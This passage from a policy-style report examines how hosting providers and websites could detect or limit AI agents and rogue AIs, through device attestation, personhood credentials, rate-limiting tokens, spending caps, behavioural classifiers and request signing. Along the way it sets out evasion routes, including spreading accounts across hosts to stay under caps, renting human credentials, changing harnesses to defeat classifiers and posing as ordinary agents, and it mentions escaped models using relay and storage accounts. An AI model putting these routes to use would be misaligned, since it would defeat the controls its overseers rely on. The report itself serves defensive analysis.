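Here $N$ and $e$ are the issuer's public key, and "mod $N$" means the remainder after dividing by $N$. The issuer signs with its private number $d$, and the phone then divides out $r$:

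$$s' = (m')^{d} \bmod N, \qquad s = s'\,r^{-1} \bmod N = m^{d} \bmod N$$

A toy example uses a key with $N=33$, $e=3$ and $d=7$, a token of 5 and a random number of 2. The issuer receives 7 and returns 28. The phone turns 28 into 14 and gives the website the pair 5 and 14. The website can check the pair because $14^3$ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The issuer never saw either number, and it can't use its record of the 7 to work out which token it signed, because a token of 10 disguised with 16 would also have produced a 7. Real keys are hundreds of digits long and real tokens need some extra preparation, but the principle is the same.

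The cryptography protects only the token, so a site can still recognise a returning visitor by IP address or cookie. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) adds that privacy in Apple's system depends on the attester and the issuer not pooling their records, because the combined records would let them track users.

Apple's check examines the device, although Tatoris and Guerreiro write that visitors can "prove they're human" this way. The browser fetches the token in the background, so an agent operating Safari on its user's Mac would presumably receive the same tokens as the user. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024) are more cautious. In *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, which describes the general design behind these tokens, they call them a low-quality signal that a visitor is probably not an attacking bot. They add that because the site doesn't know which attester vouched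 for a visitor, one compromised attester makes every token from that issuer untrustworthy until somebody fixes the problem.

Mozilla mainly objects that attestation gives manufacturers control over who can use the web. Web Environment Integrity, which Google abandoned in 2023, would have certified the browser as well as the device, so websites could have shut out any browser they chose. Cloudflare proposes judging any such scheme by whether anyone in the world can build their own device or browser and still get access. It says "we should stop" if attestation by particular manufacturers becomes the only signal that works.

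A more practical problem for hosting companies is that many of their customers use Linux computers or manage servers with scripts, and no manufacturer vouches for either.

### How an issuer vouches for a person

A personhood credential certifies a person instead of a device. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, define it as a digital certificate showing that the issuer believes the holder is a real person to whom it has not already issued one. The proposal came from a large group at OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and non-profits. They assumed that AI systems could neither pass as a person offline nor break the best cryptography, so they based enrolment on something physical and protected the rest with cryptography.

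Each issuer must give a person at most one credential, and must either make credentials expire or recheck their holders from time to time. The credential must also keep its holder's visits private. Each service sees a pseudonym that works only there, and it can't use the credential to connect the holder's activity at different services, even if it works with an issuer.

In a typical design, the holder's phone keeps a secret $x$ and calculates a separate pseudonym for each service:

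$$\text{pseudonym} = F(x, \text{service})$$

The phone then gives the service a zero-knowledge proof that an issuer certified the secret, without revealing the secret. Somebody who returns to a hosting company after a ban would produce the same pseudonym as before. This pseudonym is stronger than the hashed usernames that Cloudflare offers, because a banned customer can choose a new username but not a new $x$.

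Adler and colleagues want several issuers, because a single one would have too much power over people's access to the internet. Having several issuers lets each person open more accounts. Someone with credentials from four issuers could open twelve accounts at a host that allows three per credential, which is still a severe restriction for somebody who wants ten thousand.

### Where the documents come back

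An issuer has to establish that an applicant exists and hasn't enrolled before. Adler and colleagues list three ways to do so:

- **Identity documents.** The issuer can read the signed chip in a modern passport, for example. A photograph of a driving licence is much weaker evidence, because AI can forge it.
- **Biometrics.** The issuer measures an iris or a fingerprint and compares it with those of everyone already enrolled.
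- **Vouching by other people.** This can show that somebody exists, but a person with two separate circles of friends may be able to enrol twice. Such systems also often start with a group of members whom somebody has verified by documents, biometrics or a meeting in person.

A provider that accepts these credentials can therefore avoid handling documents or biometrics, but usually because another organisation has handled them. People without official identity documents may lose access as a result, and Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that there are around 850 million of them. *Clear Human Web* (2026), a later design in which a person vouches for every client, depends on a state-issued identity in the user's digital wallet. It excludes foreigners without such an identity, and a state that revokes someone's identity also stops them from getting new proofs.

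The best-known deployment is World ID, from a company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) describes three levels of proof: a selfie, a government document, or an iris scan at a device called an orb. Each business chooses which level to require. A selfie gives rather weak protection, since Adler and colleagues were already warning in 2024 that AI could fake one.

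World reported about 17.9 million sign-ups by April 2026, up from 6 million in July 2024. Only about 1.1 million were in North America, so an American hosting company that required World ID would turn away nearly all its customers. Zoom, DocuSign and Tinder are among the firms adopting or testing World ID. But Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity* reports layoffs and plans for a smaller presence in most of World's markets, while the company looks for business customers.

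### When somebody else uses the credential

A real person can enrol honestly, open a hosting account and give an agent the password. An AI then runs the account even though every check worked as intended.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a service may struggle to notice when a customer has handed over an account after signing up. They suggest looking for signs such as activity at all hours of the day. The provider would then be detecting agents by their behaviour again, and this particular sign would fail at a hosting company, where servers normally run all night.

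World has made some of this lending official with AgentKit, a set of tools that lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an agent (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*, the user connects their proof of being human, generates an API key and links an agent such as Claude Code or Codex. A website can then confirm that the agent acts for a unique person.

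Linking an agent to a verified person lets a provider hold that person responsible if the agent misbehaves. But an API key generally works for whoever has it. If another AI stole the key, the website might confirm that a verified person was behind that AI when the person knew nothing about it. An agent that took over an unlocked phone could likewise pass a device check. Attestation shows that a device passed a test, and a personhood credential shows that somebody enrolled, but neither shows who is acting now.

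People also sell credentials. In 2023, Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* repeated a Chinese report that iris scans were on sale for less than $30. It was unclear whether the scans were genuine or had worked. World, then called Worldcoin, denied a problem with scans but said it had found several hundred cases of fraud. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* reports that the company was more worried about people selling World IDs after verification. Selling a verified ID is harder to prevent than fake enrolment, because a real person enrolled.

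An AI may be able to arrange such a deal itself. *Clear Human Web* cites research by Mehta on a marketplace where AI agents offer to pay human workers. The jobs include credential fraud and getting around authentication, at a median price of $25. The paper's design doesn't prevent people from renting out their identity, but each rental uses up one of the limited number of identities that a person has on each site in a given period.

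Issuers can respond by checking the holder more often. World offers a face check at the moment of use, which the company calls "real-time proof of presence", according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication*. This should make a stolen credential much less useful. It does less to stop someone from willingly selling their credential, since they can return to the camera whenever the buyer asks. If each appearance cost $25, a monthly check would add only $300 a year to the cost of running a server.

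Adler and colleagues claim only that credentials limit the scale of deception. They write that somebody might still give an AI their one verified dating profile, but that a swindler will have less success with one profile than with many. This is a fair defence for dating sites and social networks, but a rogue AI looking for computers to run on may need only a few accounts.

### Limiting visitors without identifying them

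Mozilla is also mainly concerned with scale. It argues that bots do harm because they can act far faster and more often than people, so a site that could enforce a rate limit on every visitor wouldn't need to know who they were. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced that it was developing a protocol for this, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), with the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge.

PACT starts from something that an attacker can't cheaply obtain in bulk, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an account in good standing. The company that provides it, which Mozilla calls an Anchor, issues tokens called Endorsements to the user's browser. When the user visits another site, the browser exchanges an Endorsement for a Credential from a Moderator, the party that enforces the site's limit. The Moderator learns that one of the Anchors it trusts has vouched for the visitor, but not which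 one.

The Credential can contain a hidden counter. The Moderator can raise it when a visitor behaves well and lower it after abuse, without seeing its value or recognising the visitor. This fixes a weakness in older tokens, which nobody can cancel after they are issued. In Cloudflare's example, a client receives 100 tokens, starts causing trouble after a session or two, and can still use the rest.

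An agent could carry its user's Credential, and the site would give it no more access than the user gets. An agent's operator could also vouch for it. Either way, the site would not need a separate bot detector, and most users would not have to show a passport or scan an iris. Mozilla says many details still need work, including a proper security analysis.

Mozilla points out that a subscription costs an attacker as much as it costs an honest user. This makes a thousand false visitors expensive, but a rogue AI with some money could buy one subscription and become an ordinary visitor. A human rate of use is also hard to define for a rented server, since people rent servers to do things faster and for longer than they could themselves.

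### Limiting the action

The other alternative puts the controls on what an account does. Loosemore's August 2026 briefing sets out one version, called Know Your Agent. (Akamai uses the same phrase for verifying an agent's identity when it registers.) Loosemore's version has three checks before any request with serious consequences:

1. **Who sent it?** The service checks the operator's signature.
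2. **What did the person allow?** The service checks that the user's permission covers this exact action and that nobody has cancelled it.
3. **What does the service itself allow?** The service applies its own spending caps and list of permitted actions. It asks the person to confirm anything unusual or irreversible.

If all three succeed, the service acts and sends the person a receipt, so they can challenge or undo what the agent did. If any fails, the service refuses and gives a reason.

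In Loosemore's diagram, the opening check applies the rule "No signature, no entry". That can work on a channel built for agents, but not at the ordinary login page, where an undeclared agent presents no signature. There, the service has only its own limits, confirmations and means of redress. These protect it from both undeclared and hijacked agents, because they don't depend on the agent behaving well.

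These measures would have helped in several of the cases already described. Andrew Bird could have learned from a confirmation step that moving up the gym's waiting list meant removing another member, and an undo function would have restored that member's place. Stripe's default cap of $100 would soon have stopped the agent that kept ordering large machines at AWS, and a receipt after the first order could have alerted the owner a day sooner.

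But the confirmation has to reach a person. Many services confirm orders by email, and an agent that manages its user's inbox can click the link. A hosting company would do better to send the request to a device the agent doesn't control, or to ask for a face check. DocuSign and Okta are working with World on such checks, to show that a human approved a signature or an agent's action. A rogue AI that opened its own account would have supplied the contact details, so the confirmation request, the receipt and the offer to undo the order would all go to the AI.

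Loosemore acknowledges that there is little experience to draw on. Early payment schemes suggest that signed instructions, restricted means of payment and good records can work together, but he doesn't know whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing. The approach also doesn't address the number of requests. Objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service to file them, and each objection may have been proper.

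### A rented server under both sets of rules

A hosting company could combine the two approaches by asking each new customer for a personhood credential, allowing one account per person and capping spending at $100 a month. The cap would prevent runaway orders. Similar limits on outgoing mail and traffic would restrict spam and attacks on other sites. The credential would prevent one person from opening hundreds of accounts to get round the limits.

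Now suppose a rogue AI wants $5,000 worth of servers a month. It needs fifty accounts at $100 each, and it can spread them over several hosts. If $B$ is its monthly budget, $c$ the cap per account, $a$ the number of accounts that each host allows per person, and $M$ the number of hosts, then

$$\text{credentials needed} = \left\lceil \frac{B}{c \times a \times M} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With five hosts, the AI needs ten people's credentials. With fifty hosts it needs one, because a single credential is good for one account at each. As with Cloudflare's hashed usernames, the hosts couldn't compare pseudonyms to find out that they shared a customer.

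An AI that needed a lot of hardware would probably have to exceed the cap somewhere, because fifty small servers at fifty companies are less useful than one large cluster. This may be the best argument for using caps against rogue AI. Caps do much less to stop an AI from storing a copy of its files, relaying traffic or running a small program that calls a model elsewhere. The models that broke out in July used one outside account as a relay and another for storage, and neither job necessarily requires an expensive machine.

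Caps can't stay low for everyone either, because legitimate businesses grow. A host would raise the limit for customers who pay on time and attract no complaints, much as PACT lets a visitor earn more access through good behaviour, and a patient AI could qualify too. The host could ask for documents before raising the limit, which would spare most customers the paperwork and concentrate checks on those who want a lot of hardware. An AI that rents one small server and pays its bill would never be asked for documents.

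## Do detectable differences survive an agent that adapts?

An AI that rents one small server and pays its bill may never have to show an identity document, so a hosting company can detect it only from its software and behaviour. The classifiers of early 2026 detected plenty of differences there, but mostly in agents that weren't trying hard to hide. People disagree about how many of these differences would remain if an agent did try.

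One side argues that any published sign of an agent will disappear, because developers who know what a detector measures can adjust their agents until the difference is gone. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) accept in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* that any behaviour that separates people from agents may become "a target for optimization".

Others reply that removing one sign achieves little, because a detector can compare many signs and a disguise has to make all of them agree. This is why the commercial stealth modes that Fayolle and colleagues tested often made agents easier to spot. Kang and colleagues also found that network traces and behaviour on the page complemented each other. Defenders can also retrain their classifiers as agents change their behaviour.

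Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, provide the best evidence for the second side. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a browser through Playwright, a widely used automation tool, and 1,274 more in which the agent imitated people with four increasing levels of effort. Their detectors caught every session at every level. They could delete 15 of their 17 behavioural measures before the detector missed an agent.

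The signs all came from the way Playwright operates a browser and had little to do with how Claude reasons. The fifteen spare signs therefore give little protection if an agent using a different tool produces none of them. Choudhary and colleagues did not test such agents, but they expect some would escape their detector.

### Recognising a model by its actions

The evidence on retraining comes mainly from *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether a website could identify the language model controlling a visitor's browser only from activity on its own pages. The study assumes that the site has already identified the visitor as automated. It includes no human visitors, so it can't show how well the method would separate agents from human customers.

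Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, looked up answers on Wikipedia and chose products on Amazon through the same harness. A script on each page recorded their clicks, scrolling, key presses and page changes. The researchers reduced each session to 41 measurements, such as the average gap between actions and the share of clicks that landed on links, and trained a classifier to identify the model from them.

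It identified models with an F1 score of up to 0.96, reached on one of four sets of tasks for the easiest model to identify, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite. The average over all 14 models was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the set. The lowest score for any model was 0.45, still well above the 0.07 or so expected from random guessing.

The classifier's average score rose from 0.27 after ten recorded events to 0.56 after fifty and 0.72 after a hundred, compared with 0.75 for complete sessions. A short sign-up form might not produce enough events, but a customer who uses a web control panel every week would.

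Lugoloobi and colleagues found no meaningful relation between how well a model answered questions and how easily the classifier recognised it. The models differed widely in ability. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% correctly and UI-TARS-1.5, a small model built for operating screens, answered 3%. The study therefore shows no sign that traces fade as models improve, which might happen if better models all settled on the same efficient way of working. However, fourteen models are too few to rule out a weak relation, and the test compared models with one another, not with people.

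### When the agent changes

The classifier did much worse when something about the agent or its task changed. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested several such changes, then retrained the classifier with examples of the new conditions. The scores below are averages over the models in each test.

| What changed | Models | Score from guessing | Before the change | After the change | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
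| The harness | 6 | 0.17 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Instructions to follow a fixed browsing procedure | 4 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| The set of tasks, on the same website | 14 | 0.07 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.71–0.81 |

When the harness changed, the classifier's accuracy fell to roughly chance, because the patterns it had learned for each model in one harness didn't help it in the other. When trained on both harnesses, it identified the models in either one nearly as well as before.

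Random delays between actions had a similar effect. The original classifier relied heavily on timing, so its score dropped sharply as the delays grew. Retraining on delayed sessions recovered most of the loss, because the new classifier relied more on the models' actions than on their timing.

These results support the claim that defenders can catch up, and doing so appears to take little time and data. Fitting the classifier to all 14 models took about three seconds on one set of tasks. About a third of the recorded sessions, or around 50 per model for most task sets, were enough to come close to the best score.

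However, the researchers ran the agents themselves, so they knew which model had produced each session and under which conditions, and could label every session correctly. A provider can do the same with any agent on the market. Collecting the study's sessions took about three days, and access to the commercial models cost $2,890. But a provider can't buy a rogue AI's private harness and run it 50 times. To get labelled sessions from that AI, the provider would first have to find some of its accounts by other means, and finding those accounts is what the classifier was meant to do.

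### Models the classifier has never met

A provider could instead look for visitors that match nothing it knows. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by leaving one model out of the training data, then checking whether the classifier treated its sessions as more unfamiliar than those of the other 13. They report a measure called AUROC, or AUC for short:

$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{score of a random unknown session} > \text{score of a random known session})$$

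On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1, the results ranged from 0.38 to 0.84, depending on the model and the task. Most models scored above 0.60, which is better than guessing but far too weak to justify closing accounts.

Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to recognise when the classifier had trained on it, but it scored below 0.5 on three of the four task sets when it was left out of training. The classifier rated its sessions as more familiar than those of models it had trained on. A distinctive model can therefore still pass as another one if its distinctive features are not among the patterns the classifier has learned to use. The best result for a model left out of training was 0.84, for GPT-5.4.

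Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that a site could start collecting examples of a model once it notices that the model is unfamiliar, even if it can't yet name it. That is a sensible use of a weak signal, provided the site can investigate many false alarms. It would help much less with a model like Seed-2.0-Lite, whose sessions looked no more unfamiliar than those of known models on most of the task sets.

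### How people and agents do the same task

Rmus and colleagues looked for differences that might be harder to remove than those caused by an agent's harness. They used 30 tasks that each took less than a minute. Most came from cognitive psychology, such as deciding whether a rotated shape is a mirror image. They compared 97 people recruited online with 150 runs by AI agents, 50 each by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

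For each task, they measured both the result and how the participant reached it. In one card game, for example, the player draws repeatedly from four decks with different risks. The result is how well the player does, and the process includes how often the player stays with a deck after a win or leaves it after a loss.

People and agents got statistically similar results on 13 of the 30 tasks. On those 13, a classifier that saw only the results barely did better than guessing, with an average AUC of 0.55, while one that saw how the participants did the task reached 0.88. On the other 17 tasks, the two classifiers scored 0.80 and 0.87 respectively, so the process was about equally informative whether or not the agents matched people's results. The tasks included two CAPTCHAs, on which agents and people were about equally accurate but clicked the pictures in different patterns.

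With an AUC of 0.88, the classifier would still rate a random person as more machine-like than a random agent about one time in eight. The agents were only three models, run 50 times each, so the classifier may partly have learned patterns specific to those three. All three date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. They worked from still screenshots while a separate program turned their answers into clicks, so part of the difference may again come from the harness.

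Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company that verifies users are human, so they have an interest in finding a lasting difference. They nevertheless tested how far the difference could shrink by training open models on human data. The training narrowed it, but mostly on the tasks that the models had trained on.

The proposed answer is to keep generating new tasks. hCaptcha already does something like this with its puzzles, but a program that generates puzzles and answers also generates training material. Defenders are a little better off here, because a program can work out the right answer to a new task but not how a person would go about it, so an attacker would need fresh recordings of people.

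The defender needs those recordings too, because it can't recognise unusual card play without knowing what normal play looks like. A large CAPTCHA company could collect them from its ordinary traffic within hours. A small hosting company with 20 sign-ups a day would have to buy the service from another company and persuade its customers to play cards before renting a server.

### Who has the last move

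The apparent contradiction between these experiments comes largely from whether the agents or the classifier adapted last. Lugoloobi and colleagues let the agents change and then retrained the classifier, which mostly recovered. Rmus and colleagues chose their measurements first, then trained models to match human behaviour without retraining the classifier on those models, and the gap narrowed. The exception is the experiment by Choudhary and colleagues, in which the agents adapted last and were still detected, but they could change only what one automation tool allowed.

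Outside an experiment, each side can keep responding to the other's changes. The outcome depends on how quickly each side learns that its current method has stopped working, and the two sides learn this from different evidence.

An agent learns from how the site treats it. If the site blocks it at once, the agent or its developer knows that something revealed it and can try again. If the site lets it in and reviews the account a week later, the agent learns much less, because it can't easily tell which of several hundred actions exposed it. But the account stays open for that week, which may be acceptable for a small server but not for one that is already attacking other machines.

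A provider can retrain its classifier on accounts it later discovers to be AI. This works reasonably well for most abuse, because spam leads to complaints and stolen cards lead to disputed payments, and each one gives the provider a labelled example. It works least well against the customer this report is about, a rogue AI that pays on time and bothers nobody, because nobody complains about it. The provider counts it as a satisfied customer, and may even train its next classifier on that account as an example of normal human behaviour.

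The provider does have one lasting advantage. If it keeps its logs, it can run next year's detector on this year's behaviour, which the agent can no longer change. Suppose that a host reviews every account once a month and each review has an independent 5% chance of catching a hidden agent. The chance of catching it at least once in two years is then about 71%. In practice the chance would probably be lower, because a detector that missed an agent in March will probably miss it again in April unless somebody has improved it. Human customers go through the same reviews. If each review wrongly flags 1% of them, and the errors are also independent, about 21% of the host's human customers will be flagged at least once within two years.

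### What a mistake costs each side

A provider that closes a person's account by mistake loses that customer, and perhaps others who hear about it. Call this cost $C$. A provider that leaves an abusive account open suffers some loss $L$. If $p$ is its estimate of the chance that the account is abusive, closing it makes financial sense only when

$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

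Suppose that losing a good customer costs a host $200 and keeping an abusive one costs it $50. The host should then close an account only if it is more than 80% sure that the customer is abusive, and none of these studies shows that its classifier can reach that certainty about real customers. If a mistaken flag led only to a short review that cost $5, the host could act at about 9%. Cheap responses let a host act on weaker evidence, so an adapting agent has to hide its differences much more thoroughly to avoid them.

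The calculation changes when other people bear the harm. A rogue AI that pays its bills may cost the host nothing, while the damage falls on whoever the AI attacks or deceives. If that damage added $1,750 to the loss, the sensible threshold for closing the account would fall from 80% to 10%. A host that considers only its own money has no reason to set the threshold that low, however good its detector is.

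The longer an agent has been a customer, the more it can lose from a mistake. If a host rejects its sign-up, the agent loses an email address and a few minutes, and it can try another host. If it loses a server it has used for months, it could also lose stored files, running programs and the reputation that had earned it a higher spending limit. This is another reason for providers not to put all their effort into the sign-up page, where an agent can fail many times and lose little.

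### Looking human or looking ordinary

An agent may not have to pass as a person if sites treat agents as a separate kind of visitor. Choudhary and colleagues criticise detectors that sort visitors only into people and bots. When they trained four such detectors without any examples of AI agents, one misclassified 39% of agents as human and another misclassified none. Adding "agent" as a third category removed the errors. The researchers see this category as a way for sites to give agents their own rules, and many sites will want to do that because some agents belong to customers.

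On a site that welcomes agents, a rogue AI only needs to look like the other agents, and gains nothing by looking human. It needs even less disguise at a hosting company, where scripts are normal. Agents that use a popular model in a popular harness leave similar traces. Even if a classifier correctly identified an account as running on GPT-5.4 in a common harness, the host would still not know whether a small business or no one was operating it.

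Large providers seem to be planning for this. Google Cloud is building risk models that divide traffic into "agentic" and "non-agentic", then judge both kinds by the account's reputation and its behaviour over time. Google says a trusted identity isn't enough to stop an agent that has been compromised or gone rogue. Under this approach, an agent that goes undetected still has to behave like a good customer.

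Identifying the model could be more useful after an escape. If an AI company discovered that one of its models had escaped, it could record the model doing a few dozen tasks and give the recordings to providers, who could search for accounts that behave similarly. The work of Lugoloobi and colleagues suggests that this would be quick, but that the search would fail if the escaped model used a different harness from the one in the recordings. The search would also find nothing at a host whose customer never opened a web page.

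Legitimate operators also have a reason to blur these traces. Lugoloobi and colleagues present their result mainly as a danger to users, because a hostile website that knows which model is visiting can choose an attack that works on that model. If operators respond by making their agents harder to recognise, providers will lose some of their evidence even if no rogue AI tries to hide, and an agent that is hard to identify will look less suspicious than it does now.

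### Agents built to hide and agents that decide to hide

People may build an agent that hides what it is, whether for fraud, to scrape websites or to test detectors. An AI with an ordinary harness may also decide, during a task or after escaping from its operator, that it would do better if nobody noticed it was an AI.

In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) built an agent that evaded the published detectors they tried, although the detectors still caught partly disguised versions. Classifiers retrained on the agent's output could partly tell it from people, but when its family of agents was left out of the training data, detection fell to about the level of guessing. The human samples were small, so the exact size of the remaining difference is uncertain, but the dependence on training examples matches what Lugoloobi and colleagues found with unknown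 models.

This weakens the argument that many signs are too hard to fake together, because a small university group faked them together against the detectors available in 2026. The argument still applies to careless disguises, which are probably most of the disguises a provider meets.

None of these studies tested an agent that chose on its own to avoid detection. In each one, people set that goal and did the engineering. An AI acting alone would need to have the goal of avoiding detection, guess what the provider measures, and be able to change the software that makes it detectable. The last requirement is an obstacle for an agent inside a commercial product, because the company controls the harness and the model can only choose how to use it. For example, two of the commercial agents that Rilla and colleagues tested kept trying to paste text, contrary to their instructions.

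A rogue AI running on its own server would face fewer obstacles. It could choose its harness or write a new one, which is ordinary programming work, and it could use software that people had built to avoid detection. Both kinds of agent would then leave the same traces, so the distinction between them would matter less to a provider. Against a private detector, though, the AI couldn't practise as freely as Nilforushan and colleagues, who could run the published detectors on their own machines as often as they liked. It would have to practise on the real one, and every failed attempt would add to the provider's records.

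An AI that decides to hide may reveal that decision in its reasoning and commands as well as on the provider's page. The operator of a hosted agent can record both, and might notice the agent planning to pass as a person before it opens an account. A rogue AI has no operator to keep such records, and the hosting company sees only the requests that arrive.

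## What can be done about agents that do not sign?

A signed request would help a hosting company work out who is behind an account, but an AI that wants to go unnoticed has no reason to sign. The main objection to Web Bot Auth has four steps:

1. Signing is voluntary. An unsigned request is still a valid web request, and nearly every site answers it.
2. Operators who expect trouble if a site recognises their agent will leave the signature off.
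3. People's browsers don't sign, and neither do most honest agents.
4. A provider therefore learns almost nothing from a missing signature.

Nobody seriously disputes the first step. On the second, Taylor (2026), in *Web Bot Auth*, expects large, reputable operators to sign because they would lose customers if blocked, and expects ticket scalpers and scrapers not to. Taylor works for Prosopo, which sells bot protection and benefits if signatures are not enough, but scalpers have little apparent reason to sign. Wang and colleagues add that even benign operators may not adopt signing, or may use it inconsistently.

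The third step describes current practice, which could change. Defenders of signing reply that once honest agents sign, providers can be stricter with automation that doesn't sign.

### How many agents sign

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey of what agents disclose. It covers 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Only ChatGPT's agent signed its requests. Seven agents published a stable name and a list of network addresses, which is the older way to let sites verify an agent. Six gave a browser name like Chrome's and connected from home or local networks, which made their traffic look like a person's. For 21, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI.

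The index relies on public documents and some correspondence with developers, only four of whom gave substantive comments. The researchers did not test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their developers have documented. Thirteen of the 30 agents are business platforms, many of which work mainly through connections to a company's own software. For both reasons, 21 is probably an overestimate of how many agents visit other companies' websites without identifying themselves as AI agents.

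Signing has spread since then. CHEQ, another company that sells protection against bots, lists Google, Shopify and Amazon among the adopters, and says Shopify's signed agents qualify for higher rate limits. Google still signs only some requests. However, its agent also gives its name in the user-agent header and comes from published IP addresses, according to TollBit (2026), a company that helps publishers charge for AI traffic. A site can therefore recognise the agent even when the signature is missing.

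No one seems to have published the share of agent traffic that was signed in 2026. HUMAN Security's *The CISO's Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* has the closest figures, which are for 2025. ChatGPT's agent, which signed its requests, accounted for 0.2% of the AI-driven traffic that the company observed, and Perplexity's Comet browser, which did not, accounted for 0.4%. Nearly all the rest came from crawlers and tools that fetch pages for chatbots. Both figures are small and rounded, but they suggest that Comet produced about twice as much traffic as ChatGPT's agent.

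Any such figure will tend to make signing look more common among agents than it is, because signed requests are easy to count, while agents that pass as people are counted as human.

*Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* puts agents at 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025, nearly 80 times the level of a year earlier. About 77% of their activity was on product and search pages. The rest included account and login pages, which matter more to a hosting company.

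An agent that identifies itself may still ignore a site's requests. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to ask bots to stay out of certain pages. PPC Land reports that OpenAI used to say the tool that fetches pages for ChatGPT users follows this file, but removed that statement in December 2025. Google says its own tools of this kind generally ignore the file because a person requested the page. Anthropic says all three of its bots follow it.

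### Amazon and Perplexity

The best-known dispute over an undeclared agent concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated this after the launch.

According to the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the dispute centres on Perplexity's decision not to announce in the user-agent header that a user had switched on the assistant. This announcement would have let Amazon block the assistant. Amazon says Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause AI shopping, then resumed it with the assistant disguised as ordinary Chrome, as reported in Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping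 bot*. The companies still disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the header after Amazon first blocked the assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It argued that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts without Amazon's permission, that the customers' consent was not enough, and that Perplexity was responsible for what the assistant did because Perplexity's servers directed it. Amazon also showed that its staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

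Perplexity replied that its servers never contact Amazon's. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity and receives instructions on where to go next. Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* also quotes Perplexity's complaint that Amazon objects to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

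In March 2026 a district judge sided with Amazon and temporarily barred the assistant from customers' accounts, but a higher court soon put the order on hold. The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the order on 4 August. Judge Smith wrote that the assistant is a tool and that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers. He also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling as a commonsense reading of the law.

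The decision is narrow. It interprets the word "access" in two hacking laws, and Amazon can still regulate its store through its terms of service. It concerns agents that run on the shopper's own machine (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). A court might treat an agent that runs on its operator's servers differently, because those servers do contact the shop.

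Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then relied more on contract law. In an amended complaint of 21 September, it also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

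Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Amazon said Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said Muse cannot see passwords, and had declined Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse, so shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon got a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking the store's conditions of use.

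The Perplexity case is still running, and the court has not yet decided whether a shop can make an agent identify itself. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the judge had dismissed parts of the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

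The dispute shows that the objection's second step applies more broadly than it first appears. Comet was hiding from Amazon while doing legitimate shopping that its users had requested. Perplexity's reason was commercial, since Amazon would have blocked an honestly labelled agent. However, Amazon knew whom to write to and sue. A court could order Perplexity or Meta to label its agent, but a rogue AI has no company behind it that a court could order to do so.

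### What changes if honest agents sign

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) describes a way to separate honest agents from the rest. Each site would publish a short file listing what agents may do there, so that well-behaved agents could comply. Site owners could then concentrate on blocking agents that break the rules instead of blocking all agents. Taylor expects sites to make a similar division, judging signed agents by who they are and all others by how they behave.

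Suppose a site's 1,000 visitors are 900 people, 98 honest agents and 2 harmful agents that never sign. The table compares the site when few honest agents sign and when most do.

| | 8 honest agents sign | 90 honest agents sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned visitors, including people | 992 | 910 |
| Share of them that are harmful agents | 0.20% | 0.22% |
| Unsigned agents | 92 | 10 |
| Share of them that are harmful | 2.2% | 20% |

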